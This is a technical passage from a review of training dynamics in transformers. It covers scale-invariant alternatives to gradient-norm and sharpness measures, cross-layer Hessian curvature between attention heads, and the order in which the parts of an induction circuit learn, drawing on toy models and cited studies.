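The same objection applies to gradients. In *Same Function, Different Gradients*, Kim (2026) measured how much rescaling changes the ranking of heads by gradient norm. In each test, Kim rescaled the heads of one layer by different factors, checked that the model's predictions hadn't changed, and compared the rankings before and after.

In 66 such tests on text classifiers, the median overlap between the two lists of top three heads was one third. In a layer with 12 heads, two unrelated rankings would share a quarter of their top three on average, so little of the original ranking remained. The overlap depends on the amount of rescaling. In 324 tests on DistilBERT, a small language model, it averaged 0.787 under mild rescaling and 0.512 under aggressive rescaling.

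No ranking is out of reach. If $g_Q$ and $g_K$ are a head's query and key gradients, rescaling by $c$ changes its combined gradient norm to

$$\sqrt{\lVert g_Q\rVert^2/c^2 + c^2\lVert g_K\rVert^2}\,.$$

This has a minimum of $\sqrt{2\lVert g_Q\rVert\lVert g_K\rVert}$ but no maximum, so choosing a suitable $c$ for each head can put the heads in any order. Kim reversed the ranking of all 12 heads in a DistilBERT layer using factors between 0.159 and 4.53. No prediction changed, and no logit moved by more than 0.000008.

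The choice of scale can matter a great deal when someone acts on the ranking. In the most extreme case, Kim removed the 22 heads with the smallest gradients from a sentiment classifier, and the pruned model's accuracy was 50.92%. Rescaling before choosing the heads changed four of the 22 and gave an accuracy of 94.84%.

Kim imposed these rescalings deliberately, so they don't show how much scale distorts measurements of ordinary models. The evidence from ordinary models is mixed. In eight public models, Kim could equalize the norms of paired matrices with factors between 0.837 and 1.077, which would change a block's curvature by at most about 43%. Those factors seem to describe whole layers, and single heads may be less balanced. But Kim also reports that in the deep layers of Pythia 410M, the query and key norms drifted apart during pretraining by a factor of up to about 6. At a factor of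 6, one matrix has about six times the curvature it would have if the norms were equalized without changing the function, and the other has about one sixth.

Drift of this size is a problem even when a researcher compares each block only with its own earlier values. The drift would probably be gradual, so it is more likely to obscure a small transition than to be mistaken for a sudden one.

### Measures that do not depend on scale

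The simplest remedy is to multiply a block's gradient norm by its weight norm. Rescaling by a factor of 10 multiplies one norm by 10 and divides the other by 10, so their product stays the same. The equivalent for curvature is the block's sharpness times its squared weight norm. This score kept the same top three heads in all 66 of Kim's tests, but the algebra guarantees that result, so the tests mainly confirm that the code was correct. An alternative is to rescale each pair to equal norms before measuring.

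A second candidate is the inner product of a block's weights and its gradient. It measures how fast the loss would change if all the head's attention scores grew by the same percentage. It is always the same for the query and key weights, because enlarging either matrix has the same effect on the scores. No mixing matrix $G$ changes it, but it can be zero when the gradient isn't. This happens when the loss would fall if the head attended to different tokens, but wouldn't change if it attended more or less sharply to the same ones.

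Another approach is to take the gradient with respect to the product $W_QW_K^\top$, as though it were a single matrix. *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (François and Ravera, 2026), a conceptual paper without experiments, proposes describing attention through such products. Some components of this gradient correspond to changes the head can't make, since in GPT-2 the product is a 768 × 768 matrix whose rank can't exceed 64. RoPE causes a bigger problem because it inserts a rotation between the queries and the keys, so there is a different product for each distance between tokens.

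Riemannian measures deal with the rank limit by treating all weights with the same product as one point and measuring the slope of the loss among the products that the head can reach. Kim gives a formula that needs only the ordinary weights and gradients. With $A_Q = W_Q^\top W_Q$, $A_K = W_K^\top W_K$ and $\Psi = W_Q^\top g_Q$, the squared slope is

$$\mathrm{tr}(A_Q^{-1}g_K^\top g_K) + \mathrm{tr}(A_K^{-1}g_Q^\top g_Q) - \mathrm{tr}(A_K^{-1}\Psi^\top A_Q^{-1}\Psi).$$

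The term with $g_K$ measures how much changing the keys can affect the loss, corrected for the size of the queries. The term with $g_Q$ does the same for changing the queries, and the subtraction removes the overlap between them. For a GPT-2 head, only 64 × 64 matrices need to be inverted. Both weight matrices must have full rank, and the loss must depend only on their product, so the exact query-key version doesn't work with RoPE, though the value-output version does.

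| Measure | Unchanged by rescaling | Unchanged by rotating the head's dimensions | Unchanged by any $G$ | Separate values for queries and keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient norm or sharpness | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Weight norm × gradient norm | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Inner product of weights and gradient | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Gradient of the query-key product | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
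| Adaptive sharpness | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Riemannian gradient norm | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The most invariant measure isn't necessarily the best at detecting a transition. The two-weight example shows why:

| | Start | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product $ab$ | 0.01 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Size of the raw slope for one weight | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0 |
| Weight × slope | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0 |
| Size of the slope for the product $ab$ | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0 |
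| Trace with squared weights, as in adaptive sharpness | 0.0002 | 0.22 | 2 |

Weight norm times gradient norm rises temporarily while the loss falls, and the adjusted trace rises and stays higher. The slope with respect to the product of the weights, which here is also the Riemannian norm, is largest at the start and only declines. It correctly shows that a larger product would reduce the loss, but it doesn't mark when the network learns. Weight norm times gradient norm therefore looks like the better first choice for finding a transition, even though it is invariant to fewer transformations.

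### The optimizer works in the actual coordinates

A good reply is that gradient descent and Adam update the stored weights, so the scale of those weights affects training even though it doesn't affect the function the network currently computes.

Stability is the clearest example of a difference that an invariant measure would miss. With a learning rate of 0.1, plain gradient descent becomes unstable when the sharpness exceeds 20. The finished two-weight network has a sharpness of 2, so it recovers from a small disturbance. After the change to $a=10$ and $b=0.1$, the sharpness is 100.01, and a disturbance in the sharpest direction grows about ninefold at each step. The two networks compute the same function, and an invariant measure would give them the same value, but only the first is stable at this learning rate.

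Adam reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. It divides each update by a quantity that scales with the gradient, so in the factor-of-10 example the preconditioned curvature changes by factors of 1/10 and 10 instead of 1/100 and 100. Adam's steps are about the same size in both versions of the network, so relative to the weights, they become 10 times smaller for the enlarged query weights and 10 times larger for the reduced key weights.

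An optimizer that updates each matrix using only that matrix's gradients keeps two equivalent networks equivalent only if its step becomes 10 times larger when the gradient becomes 10 times smaller. Kim proves that no standard optimizer with a shared learning rate does this, including gradient descent, AdamW (Adam with weight decay) and Lion, which uses only the sign of each update. Weight decay doesn't rebalance the two matrices either, because it shrinks both by the same percentage.

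In one experiment, Kim trained seven language models with 124 million parameters for 10,000 steps, then copied each one, reset the optimizer, and rescaled the paired matrices in the copies, with larger factors in deeper layers. The rescaling changed the validation loss by less than 0.0001. After another 5,000 steps, the average perplexity (the exponential of the loss, so lower is better) was 20.84 for the unchanged models and 24.62 for the rescaled ones, a difference of about 0.17 nats in loss. Copies that Kim repeatedly rebalanced to equal norms reached 20.85.

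The harm varied greatly with the optimizer and the set-up. When Kim rescaled only queries and keys by factors of up to about 100 before training a 24-layer model with AdamW, perplexity rose only from 22.88 to 23.28. When Kim used Lion and rescaled all the pairs, it rose from 24.15 to 58.32. Rebalancing did not improve models that Kim had not rescaled, which suggests that the imbalance arising naturally in runs of this size does little harm.

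Any explanation of instability therefore needs both raw sharpness and the learning rate. The learning rate also affects sharpness. Cohen and colleagues (2021), cited by Andriushchenko and colleagues, studied full-batch gradient descent, which uses the whole training set at every step. They found a regime in which the top eigenvalue becomes inversely proportional to the learning rate. In that regime, a change in raw sharpness may reflect the training schedule more than what the network has learned.

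Scale can even determine whether a transition happens. Suppose the two-weight network starts at $a=1$ and $b=0.01$ instead of $a=b=0.1$. The product is 0.01 in both cases, so the function and the loss are the same. But under gradient descent with small steps, the product grows at a rate of $(a^2+b^2)(1-ab)$, which is initially 50 times higher for the unequal start. The loss of that network falls steeply from the first step, with no plateau. A measure that depends only on the function has the same value at both starting points, so it can't be used to predict which network will go through a transition.

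## Curvature shared between layers, and circuits that span two layers

A suitable choice of scale makes parameter blocks easier to compare, but a diagonal block only describes what would happen if that part of the network learned alone. An induction circuit has to develop heads in two layers, and each head is useful only if the other works. That dependence appears in the cross blocks.

### A toy circuit with three parts

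Let $a$ be how well the previous-token head records which token came before, $b$ how well the induction head matches on that record, and $c$ how strongly it copies the token it finds. If the circuit works only as well as the product of the three, a simple loss is

$$L = \tfrac12(1-abc)^2 .$$

This is an illustration, not a model of a real transformer. The real parts are matrices with a softmax between them, and they don't all have to start learning together. The second derivatives are

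$$\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial a^2} = (bc)^2, \qquad \frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial a\,\partial b} = c\,(2abc-1),$$

and the others have the same form. The mixed derivative measures how the slope for $a$ changes when $b$ changes. Early in training, better matching makes the previous-token head more useful, so the mixed derivative is negative.

| $a=b=c$ | Product $abc$ | Loss | Each diagonal entry | Each cross entry | Eigenvalues |
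|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.499 | 0.0001 | −0.0998 | −0.1995, 0.0999, 0.0999 |
| 0.464 | 0.1 | 0.405 | 0.046 | −0.371 | −0.696, 0.418, 0.418 |
| 0.737 | 0.4 | 0.180 | 0.295 | −0.147 | 0, 0.442, 0.442 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3, 0, 0 |

In the first row, the negative eigenvalue belongs to the direction that raises all three weights together. As in the two-weight example, this direction leads off the plateau, and no diagonal entry shows it.

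This eigenvalue is most negative in the second row, where the loss has fallen by only about a fifth and the diagonal entries are still small. The gradient is largest later, in the third row. In this toy example, the joint curvature therefore signals the transition most clearly shortly before its steepest part. The two-weight example had no such dip because its eigenvalue was most negative at the start. Here the cross entry between any two weights is proportional to the third weight, so it starts small and grows.

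The choice of blocks also matters, because matching and copying happen in the same head and a whole-head block would contain both $b$ and $c$. At the start, that block's lowest eigenvalue is −0.0997, half the full value, while the previous-token head's block still shows no negative curvature. A researcher who scanned whole heads might find the transition but attribute it entirely to the induction head.

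### Where two parts of a network meet

Nearly all the cross curvature at the start comes from the residual part of the Hessian. The Gauss-Newton part of each cross entry is 0.0001 and the residual part is −0.0999.

*Inter-Layer Hessian Analysis of Neural Networks with DAG Architectures* gives a rule for finding such terms in any network whose modules branch and merge. It works with the modules' outputs instead of their weights, starting at the end of the network and moving backwards. Suppose modules $v$ and $w$ both feed module $u$ and have no other connection. Then the cross block between their outputs is

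$$H_{vw} = D_{uv}^\top H_{uu} D_{uw} + \sum_i \delta_{u,i}\,\frac{\partial^2 f_{u,i}}{\partial f_v\,\partial f_w},$$

where $D_{uv}$ describes how $u$'s output responds to $v$'s, and $\delta_u$ is the slope of the loss with respect to $u$'s output $f_u$. The first term carries back curvature from $u$ and everything after it. The second arises where the branches meet. It is zero if $u$ simply adds its inputs, as the residual stream does with heads in the same layer, but usually not if $u$ multiplies them.

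Inside one head, the query at position $i$ multiplies the key at position $j$ to give a score, $s_{ij} = q_i^\top k_j/\sqrt{d_K}$. Applying the rule to the three kinds of vector in a head gives these contributions from the points where they meet:

| Pair | Contribution at position $i$ | What makes it large |
|---|---|---|
| Query $q_i$ and key $k_j$ | $\delta_{ij}\,I/\sqrt{d_K}$ | The loss depends strongly on the score |
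| Value $v_j$ and query $q_i$ | $a_{ij}\,g_i(k_j-\bar k_i)^\top/\sqrt{d_K}$ | Token $j$'s key differs from the average attended key |
| Value $v_j$ and key $k_j$ | $a_{ij}(1-a_{ij})\,g_i q_i^\top/\sqrt{d_K}$ | The head attends to token $j$ but not only to it |

Here $\delta_{ij}$ is the slope of the loss with respect to the score, $g_i$ is its slope with respect to the head's output, $a_{ij}$ is the attention share, and $\bar k_i$ is the attention-weighted mean key. The first row explains the paired eigenvalues that Ormaniec and colleagues found, because a multiple of the identity matrix in a cross block produces pairs of eigenvalues with equal size and opposite sign.

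The same reasoning extends to the induction circuit. The previous-token head writes a vector at position $j$, and the induction head's key weights $W_K$ turn it into part of the key $k_j$. Without normalization, the query-key term between that written vector and the query at position $i$ becomes

$$\frac{\delta_{ij}}{\sqrt{d_K}}\,W_K^\top .$$

This term has the same form as the residual part in the toy loss, which is the error times the remaining factor. It is large when a higher score would reduce the loss and the key weights already read some of what the previous-token head writes. If the key weights read none of it, the term is zero, so even this cross block may give little warning at the very beginning.

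The rule is a convenient way to organize older results. A corrected version of the paper withdraws its general claim of novelty and cites precedents going back to Bishop's 1992 work on exact Hessians for neural networks. The paper's experiments cover small feedforward networks, a toy attention model and the image network ResNet-18, so they don't test these terms in a language model.

### Why many Hessians look nearly block-diagonal

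A fairly large literature suggests that cross blocks hardly matter. It began with Ronan Collobert's 2004 thesis, which reported that a small classifier trained with cross-entropy had a nearly block-diagonal Hessian. His blocks were much smaller than layers, each containing the weights that feed one neuron.

Collobert attributed the pattern to cross-entropy loss. With two classes, the terms linking different neurons contain the factor $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct answer, and this factor shrinks as the network becomes confident. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Quantifying the Hessian Structure of Neural Networks*, point out that the diagonal blocks contain the same factor, so the factor can't explain why those blocks stand out. The researchers also found the pattern before training and with squared-error loss.

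Their own explanation has two parts. The first is the architecture, which keeps the interactions between neurons in the same layer small. They proved that in networks with one hidden layer, at random initialization, the ratio of off-diagonal to diagonal blocks falls as the number of classes $C$ grows, at least as fast as $1/\sqrt C$ in the hidden layer and $1/C$ in the output layer. A language model's classes are its vocabulary tokens, so $C$ is large, about 32,000 in Llama 2. But the theorem concerns neurons within one layer and doesn't apply to a circuit that spans two.

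The second part, training, does concern cross-layer curvature. Dong and colleagues trained a network with 500 inputs, 8 hidden neurons and 500 classes, sizes chosen to give both layers 4,000 weights so that half of the Hessian's entries paired weights from different layers. In their earlier test on CIFAR-100 images, that share was only about 6%, small enough to overlook. With cross-entropy, the cross-layer part started with clear stripes, which faded during training. With squared error, it had no stripes at the start.

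*On the Principles Behind Neural Network Optimizers* (Zhang, 2026), a thesis by the lead author of *Why Transformers Need Adam*, extends the experiment to four layers. The cross blocks between distant layers were dense at initialization and also faded. The thesis attributes the dense blocks to paths through the network. If a path runs through two weights, the output contains their product, which gives them a nonzero mixed derivative. In a fully connected network, nearly every pair of weights in distant layers shares a path.

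For one hidden layer, Zhang also explains the fading by showing that the cross-layer entries are approximately proportional to the optimality gap, the difference between the current loss and the lowest achievable loss. This is persuasive for the residual part, which depends on the network's errors. It can't be a general rule for the Gauss-Newton part, because the cross entries in the toy loss finish at 1, equal to the diagonal entries.

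The optimality-gap argument supports looking for cross-layer curvature before a training transition. Until the induction circuit forms, the model makes large avoidable errors on repeated text, so there is no reason to expect the curvature linking the circuit's parts to have faded. Averaging over ordinary text could hide this curvature, since other abilities the model has already learned would dominate the average. A nearly block-diagonal Hessian at the end of training is compatible with strong cross-layer curvature on the plateau.

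The thesis also includes Hessian plots for individual transformer modules. The Hessians of the query and key matrices divide into one block per head, while those of most other matrices divide into one block per row. Zhang attributes the head blocks to heads computing in parallel. Some optimizers now use this structure, and Zhang reports that the language model Kimi K3 was trained with a version of the Muon optimizer that treats each head separately. The plots are a good reason to measure heads in the same matrix separately, but they don't compare heads in different layers.

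### Small entries in a 1.5-billion-parameter model

*CommuteProp* (Chen, Luo and Liu, 2026) measured cross-layer entries in a real language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. Its method divides a model between two computers and updates each part with slightly outdated information from the rest. The resulting error depends on the cross blocks, so Chen and colleagues checked whether those blocks were small.

| Size of Hessian entries | Within a block | Between blocks | Ratio |
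|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 0.0149 | 0.00772 | 0.39 as published, 0.52 from these values |
| 99th percentile | 0.00609 | 0.000311 | 0.05 |
| Median | 0.0000405 | 0.00000281 | 0.07 |

The published ratio for the maximum doesn't match the values beside it, but with either one, the largest cross-block entry is of the same order as the largest within-block entry. A typical cross-block entry is about 14 times smaller.

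These blocks are also far larger than heads. The default split puts the first 3 of the model's 28 layers in one block, the next 22 in a second, and the last 3 in a third. If a previous-token head and an induction head were both in the middle 22 layers, the curvature between them would count as within-block. The measurement therefore provides little evidence about the cross block between two such heads.

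A more general problem is that small entries can add up to a large eigenvalue. Suppose 10,000 weights share the job of each factor in the toy loss, so that

$$a = \frac{a_1+a_2+\cdots+a_{10{,}000}}{100},$$

and likewise for $b$ and $c$. At the start, each cross entry shrinks from −0.0998 to about −0.00001. The lowest eigenvalue is still −0.1995, because moving all the weights together adds up their effects. A plot of individual entries would look almost blank in the cross blocks even though they contain nearly all the curvature.

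How much the entries add up depends on their signs. A square cross block between two GPT-2 heads would have 196,608 rows, one for each weight in a head. If every entry had the median size from the Qwen measurement and all the signs agreed, the block's largest singular value, which measures how strongly it can couple the two heads, would be about 0.55, or 37 times the largest single entry in the table. If the signs were random, it would be about 0.0025, or a sixth of that entry. Entries in diagonal blocks can add up in the same way, so a low ratio of entries doesn't determine which kind of block has more curvature.

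The number of blocks also matters. The curvature along a direction spread evenly over 28 layers is the sum of 28 diagonal terms and 756 cross terms. If the cross terms all had the same sign and each were only 7% the size of a diagonal term, together they would still contribute almost twice as much as the diagonal terms.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not estimate the overall size of the cross blocks, which would take too much computation at this scale. Granziol and Juarev's test on Qwen-0.6B suggests that it can be considerable. They found a cosine similarity of 0.31 between a layer's own contribution to the Hessian-vector product and the full product. If the layer's own contribution was roughly perpendicular to the other layers' contribution, the other layers contributed about three times as much. Noise in the products could have inflated this ratio, but it is hard to reconcile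 with negligible cross blocks.

### Training without the interactions

Another way to judge cross blocks is to leave them out of an optimizer and see whether training suffers. In the toy loss near the end of training, with $a=b=c=0.99$, the product is 0.970 and the error is 0.030. An optimizer that uses only each weight's own Gauss-Newton curvature moves every weight far enough to correct the whole error by itself. Together, the three corrections overshoot and leave an error of −0.062, which then roughly doubles in size with each step. Including the cross entries divides the correction among the weights and almost removes the error in one step. Taking steps one tenth as long also prevents the overshoot, so ignoring the interactions doesn't always cause instability.

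The experiments are mixed in the same way. In *Block-Diagonal Hessian-Free Optimization for Training Neural Networks*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2017) dropped the Gauss-Newton cross blocks from a second-order optimizer and compared the two versions on an autoencoder (a network that compresses and reconstructs images), a three-layer recurrent network and a small convolutional network. The block-diagonal version reached a lower training loss than the full one on all three, and it was also much more stable on the convolutional network.

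This does not show that the interactions were unimportant. The optimizer found each step by an iterative search with a fixed maximum number of rounds. The block-diagonal version ran a separate search for each block, and because each search covered fewer weights, it could get closer to its answer in the same number of rounds. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues also suggest that dropping the cross blocks makes the method less sensitive to noise from small batches. Both versions used steps of one tenth the computed length, which would have limited any overshoot.

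Wolinski (2023), in *Gathering and Exploiting Higher-Order Information when Training Large Structured Models*, found the opposite with a different method. It reduces the Hessian to a small table with one row and one column for each group of weights. The entry for groups $s$ and $t$ is

$$\bar H_{st} = u_s^\top H_{st}\,u_t,$$

where $u$ is usually the gradient. For two image networks, LeNet and a version of VGG-11, these tables had large entries between layers, including layers far apart. Wolinski calls the block-diagonal approximation "very rough". The optimizer also did better on both networks with the full table than with only its diagonal. But some runs of the full method became unstable because it computed very large steps, so keeping the interactions was no guarantee of stable training.

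In the most relevant experiment for transformers, Abreu, Kakade and colleagues (*The Potential of Second-Order Optimization for LLMs*, 2025) trained models with up to 150 million parameters using the full Gauss-Newton matrix. This method needed 5.4 times fewer steps than strong existing optimizers such as SOAP and Muon, and a version that ignored all interactions between layers did nearly as well. Zhang's thesis cites this as evidence that an optimizer can neglect cross-layer curvature.

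That may be right for optimizers, but it doesn't show where the curvature is. Both versions used only the Gauss-Newton part, which leaves out nearly all the cross curvature at the start of the toy transition. An optimizer can also make progress without using that curvature. In the toy loss, the gradient already points in the direction that raises all three weights together, so plain gradient descent leaves the plateau without second derivatives. Fast training without cross blocks is therefore weak evidence that a researcher can ignore them when locating a transition.

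### Following two heads through a transition

None of these studies tracked cross blocks while an induction circuit formed. Dong and colleagues, Zhang and Wolinski followed the blocks through training in networks without attention, while Chen and colleagues measured them in an already pretrained language model.

Wolinski's table would be a practical way to try it. For a two-layer model with 24 heads, a researcher would keep one head's part of the gradient, set the rest to zero, multiply by the Hessian, and take the dot product of the result with every other head's gradient. Repeating this for each head takes 24 Hessian-vector products per checkpoint and covers all 276 pairs. Repeated sequences of random tokens would work better than ordinary text, because on them the model makes the errors that an induction circuit would remove.

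Each entry describes curvature in only one direction per head and changes if the weights are rescaled. Using the head's weights for $u$ instead of its gradient removes this dependence, but the entry then describes making the existing weights larger, which may not be how the head learns.

The toy loss also gives a prediction that a researcher could write down in advance. The cross entry between the two heads should be negative on the plateau, become more negative as the circuit starts to form, and turn positive once the product $abc$ passes one half. If a pair of heads followed this pattern in several training runs and other pairs did not, that would be better evidence for a two-layer circuit than a rise in either head's own curvature.

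## The order in which the weights of an induction circuit begin to learn

In the three-factor toy loss, each part of the circuit gets a gradient only if the other two already work a little. Attention has this problem to a lesser degree, because a head that hasn't yet learned where to attend averages over all the earlier tokens, and that average contains a little of the answer if the answer is among them. The matrix that turns attended tokens into predictions can therefore start learning before the matrices that control attention.

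### A task with the answer in the context

Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023), in *Birth of a Transformer*, studied this on artificial text made of 65 different characters. Most characters follow one another with the same frequencies as in Shakespeare, but each of a few trigger characters is always followed by a partner chosen at random for that sequence. For example, "a" might always precede "b" in one sequence and "k" in the next. A model can memorize the ordinary pairs, but it has to find a trigger's partner in the context.

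An ordinary two-layer transformer predicted the partners with over 99% accuracy when the triggers were the same in every sequence, and with 95% accuracy when they varied between sequences. This counts only predictions after a pair's first appearance, because the partner is unpredictable before then. A one-layer model reached about 55%.

To see what each matrix learned, Bietti and colleagues simplified the model until only three attention matrices could change:

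- The second layer's output matrix, $W_O^{(2)}$, does the induction head's copying.
- The second layer's key matrix, $W_K^{(2)}$, does its matching.
- The first layer's key matrix, $W_K^{(1)}$, directs the previous-token head.

They left the embeddings and the other value and output matrices at their random starting values. They also replaced the query matrices with the identity, so each key matrix takes the place of the usual product of query and key matrices.

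Because they knew what each matrix should store, they could test directly whether it did. Their memory-recall probe tests a matrix on every input it should recognize and measures the share for which the correct output gets the highest score. This share is a useful standard for judging gradient norms.

### Freezing matrices for the first 300 steps

Bietti and colleagues then froze some of the matrices for the first 300 training steps to see what the others could learn. In this experiment they trained only on the predictable partners.

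The output matrix learned the correct associations on its own while attention was still nearly uniform, although the model's accuracy stayed poor. The two key matrices learned nothing until the output matrix had learned. The second-layer keys were easier to learn with the first-layer keys frozen than the first-layer keys were with the second-layer keys frozen. Training both sets of keys together seemed to help, possibly because each improves the other's gradient.

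In runs that trained everything, including a feed-forward layer, on all the text, the model learned the ordinary character pairs first. The output matrix's recall score also rose early, but in-context predictions improved only mildly. They became good later, when the key matrices caught up.

From the recall scores, Bietti and colleagues concluded that using fewer or rarer triggers mainly slowed learning in the output matrix, while changing the triggers from sequence to sequence mainly slowed learning in the key matrices. The delay between one matrix and the next therefore depends partly on the training data.

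### Why the gradient reaches the output matrix first

Their proof uses a simpler version of the task. Each text has $T$ tokens from a vocabulary of $N$. One trigger appears twice, the second time as the last token, and the model has to predict the token that followed its first appearance. All three matrices start at zero.

**The output matrix.** With every attention score at zero, the second-layer head passes on the plain average $x$ of the tokens, after its fixed value matrix. One gradient step of size $\eta$ gives

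$$W_O^{(2)} = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_k w_U(k)\,\big(\mathbb{E}[x\mid y=k]-\mathbb{E}[x]\big)^\top ,$$

where $y$ is the correct answer and $w_U(k)$ is the direction that raises the logit of token $k$. The bracket is the difference between the average context when $k$ is the answer and the average context overall. It isn't zero, because the answer is always somewhere in the text. When $k$ is the answer, the context contains on average about one extra copy of $k$, which adds $1/T$ of its vector to $x$. The output matrix therefore starts to copy every token it receives to the matching logit.

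At this point, the gradients of both key matrices are exactly zero. If the output matrix is zero, changing where the head attends does not change the prediction.

After this step the output matrix has learned what the circuit requires, but the loss has barely changed. The head still copies every token in the text about equally, so the predictions are close to random.

**The second-layer keys.** Attending to the answer's position now raises the correct logit, so the key matrix has a gradient if something distinguishes that position from the others. The untrained first layer distinguishes it weakly. That layer attends only to current and earlier tokens, so position $t$ receives an average of tokens 1 to $t$. The trigger contributes nothing to this average at positions before it, a share of $1/t$ at the answer's position right after it, and smaller shares at later positions.

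Suppose the text has 256 tokens and the answer is at position 128. The trigger makes up about 0.0078 of the first layer's average at that position, compared with 0.0028 at a typical position. The difference is small, but it has the same sign in nearly every text, so gradient updates train the second-layer keys to match the last token with traces of the same token left by the first layer.

Predictions are still mostly wrong, because every position from the trigger onwards contains some trace of the trigger. Bietti and colleagues expect the model to predict the trigger itself at this stage.

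**The first-layer keys.** A stronger trace of the trigger at the answer's position now draws more attention to it, which raises the correct logit. The trigger is always one position earlier, so the gradient strengthens attention to the preceding position. After one step, the strength of that association at position $t$ is approximately proportional to

$$\frac{1}{t}\Big(1-\frac1t\Big)\,P(\text{the trigger first appears at } t-1).$$

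This gradient depends on both of the other matrices. If either were zero, it would vanish.

The proof trains one matrix at a time in an order chosen beforehand, so it shows that this order works but doesn't show that joint training has to follow it. Starting from exactly zero also makes the result cleaner than it would be in practice. A random output matrix gives every attended token a random effect on the logits, typically about 0.09 in a model 128 dimensions wide, compared with a score of 1 for a fully stored association. These effects have no consistent relation to the right answer, so the key matrices learn little from them, but the effects still add to the keys' gradient norm.

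### Early and late positions

Because of the factor $1/t$, a previous-token head learns unevenly across positions. If the trigger were equally likely to appear anywhere, the association at position 200 would be about a tenth as strong as the one at position 20. In the experiments, the first-layer keys learned the first 64 positions much faster than later ones. Bietti and colleagues point out that the head only needs to work at each trigger's first appearance, which is usually early.

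Wang and Sato (2025) traced this to absolute position encoding in *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head*. Absolute encoding gives every position its own vector, so the model must learn a separate association for each. They repeated the derivation, in the same training order, for a simplified relative encoding that represents only the distance between tokens. Every position then contributes to the same association with "one token back", and the strength of that association no longer depends on where in the text the model uses it.

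That version stores the association separately for each vocabulary token, so the head fails on tokens that training didn't cover. A first-layer gradient could therefore be spread over positions in one model and over tokens in another.

### Nineteen numbers, of which three matter

In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) removed the need to train one matrix at a time. In their task, the model sees $N$ pairs of an item and a label, then one of the items again, and must give its label. Items, labels and position vectors are random. The model has two attention layers and a linear output layer. Each attention layer uses a single matrix for queries and keys, and writes its output to separate dimensions instead of adding it to the residual stream.

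If the vectors have $D$ dimensions, the model has $28D^2$ weights, or 28,672 for $D=32$. Muşat and colleagues proved that training moves the weights along only 19 directions in weight space, whatever the value of $D$. Rotating all the items and labels together gives data that is just as likely, so the average gradient can't depend on any particular direction in the $D$-dimensional vector space. Each block of each matrix can therefore grow only as multiples of a few fixed patterns, such as the identity matrix. These multiples are the 19 "pseudo-parameters", with 3 in the first layer, 12 in the second and 4 in the output layer. The proof assumes that the weights start at zero and the gradients are averaged over all possible data, but ordinary training on batches also produced the predicted patterns.

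Only three of the 19 were large at the end, and together they make up an induction circuit:

- $\alpha$, in the first layer, makes each label attend to the item before it.
- $\beta$, in the second layer, makes the repeated item attend to the label that has retrieved a matching item.
- $\gamma$, in the output layer, outputs the label that the second layer attended to.

The researchers then ran the training again with the other 16 held at zero. The three remaining numbers and the loss followed almost the same curves, and the circuit formed slightly earlier. So these three directions are enough to form the circuit, at least in this model. But the researchers chose them after seeing which ones had grown, so we can't conclude from this run that anyone could have picked them out in advance.

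### The slopes of the three numbers

For the confined model, Muşat and colleagues derived the loss exactly, assuming that all the vectors are perpendicular and that the question always concerns the last pair:

$$L = \gamma^2\,\frac{s^2+2N-1}{(s+2N-1)^2} - \frac{2\gamma s}{s+2N-1} + 1, \qquad s = \exp\!\Big(\frac{\beta e^\alpha}{e^\alpha+2N-2}\Big).$$

The fraction inside the exponential is $\beta$ times the share of attention that the correct label gives to its own item. While $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are small and $N$ is large, the downhill slopes are approximately

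$$\gamma:\ \frac{1-\gamma}{N}, \qquad \beta:\ \frac{\gamma}{2N^2}, \qquad \alpha:\ \frac{\beta\gamma}{2N^2}.$$

Bietti and colleagues derived the same chain of dependence. The output number can grow by itself, the second layer's number depends on the output, and the first layer's depends on both. The paper proves that the three numbers pass ½ in that order. This takes time proportional to $N$ for $\gamma$ and to $N^2$ for $\beta$ and $\alpha$, so doubling the number of pairs makes the circuit take about four times as long to form.

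### The loss falls last

Solving the paper's equations numerically for 16 pairs gives roughly these values. One unit of time corresponds to one gradient step with a learning rate of 1.

| Moment | Time | Loss | Slope for $\gamma$ (output) | Slope for $\beta$ (second layer) | Slope for $\alpha$ (first layer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1 | 0.063 | 0 | 0 |
| $\gamma$ reaches ½ | 11 | 0.977 | 0.031 | 0.001 | under 0.0001 |
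| $\beta$ reaches ½ | 260 | 0.968 | 0.0001 | 0.0023 | 0.0011 |
| $\alpha$ reaches ½ | 450 | 0.965 | 0.0004 | 0.0035 | 0.0034 |
| Loss has halved | 630 | 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.32 |

Muşat and colleagues define the induction head as present once all three numbers exceed ½, which happens at time 450. By then the loss has fallen by less than 4%, and the repeated item gives the correct label only 3.3% of its attention, up from 3.1% at the start. The loss does not fall noticeably until almost 200 time units later, so their definition marks when the weights have begun to organize, well before the model can do the task.

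Only the output layer has a gradient at the start, and training it alone can lower the loss by at most about 3%. The first layer is the last to begin learning, but it has the largest gradient by the time the loss falls steeply.

The delay is quadratic whichever threshold the paper uses. In the same equations, the loss for long contexts falls steeply at a time of about $2.5N^2$, after staying flat for nearly all of that time.

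### Memorized pairs and competing circuits

In ordinary text, a model can often guess the next token without using the context. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (Musat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) adds this possibility and extends its lead author's earlier symmetry argument to a wider family of tasks, in which the answer depends on short blocks of tokens. For a two-layer model with one head per layer, this gives 28 directions. Training concentrated on four of them: the three parts of the induction circuit and a fourth that predicts each token's usual partner from memory.

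The memorized pairs came first. Once the model knew them, they reduced the gradient for the induction circuit to about

$$f_r + (1-f_r)f_v$$

of its previous value. Here $f_r$ is the share of tokens too rare to memorize, and $f_v$ is how often a common token has an unusual partner. If both are 10%, the circuit keeps only 19% of its gradient. Repetition has the opposite effect. If the relevant pair appears twice in a long context instead of once, the gradient for the induction circuit roughly doubles.

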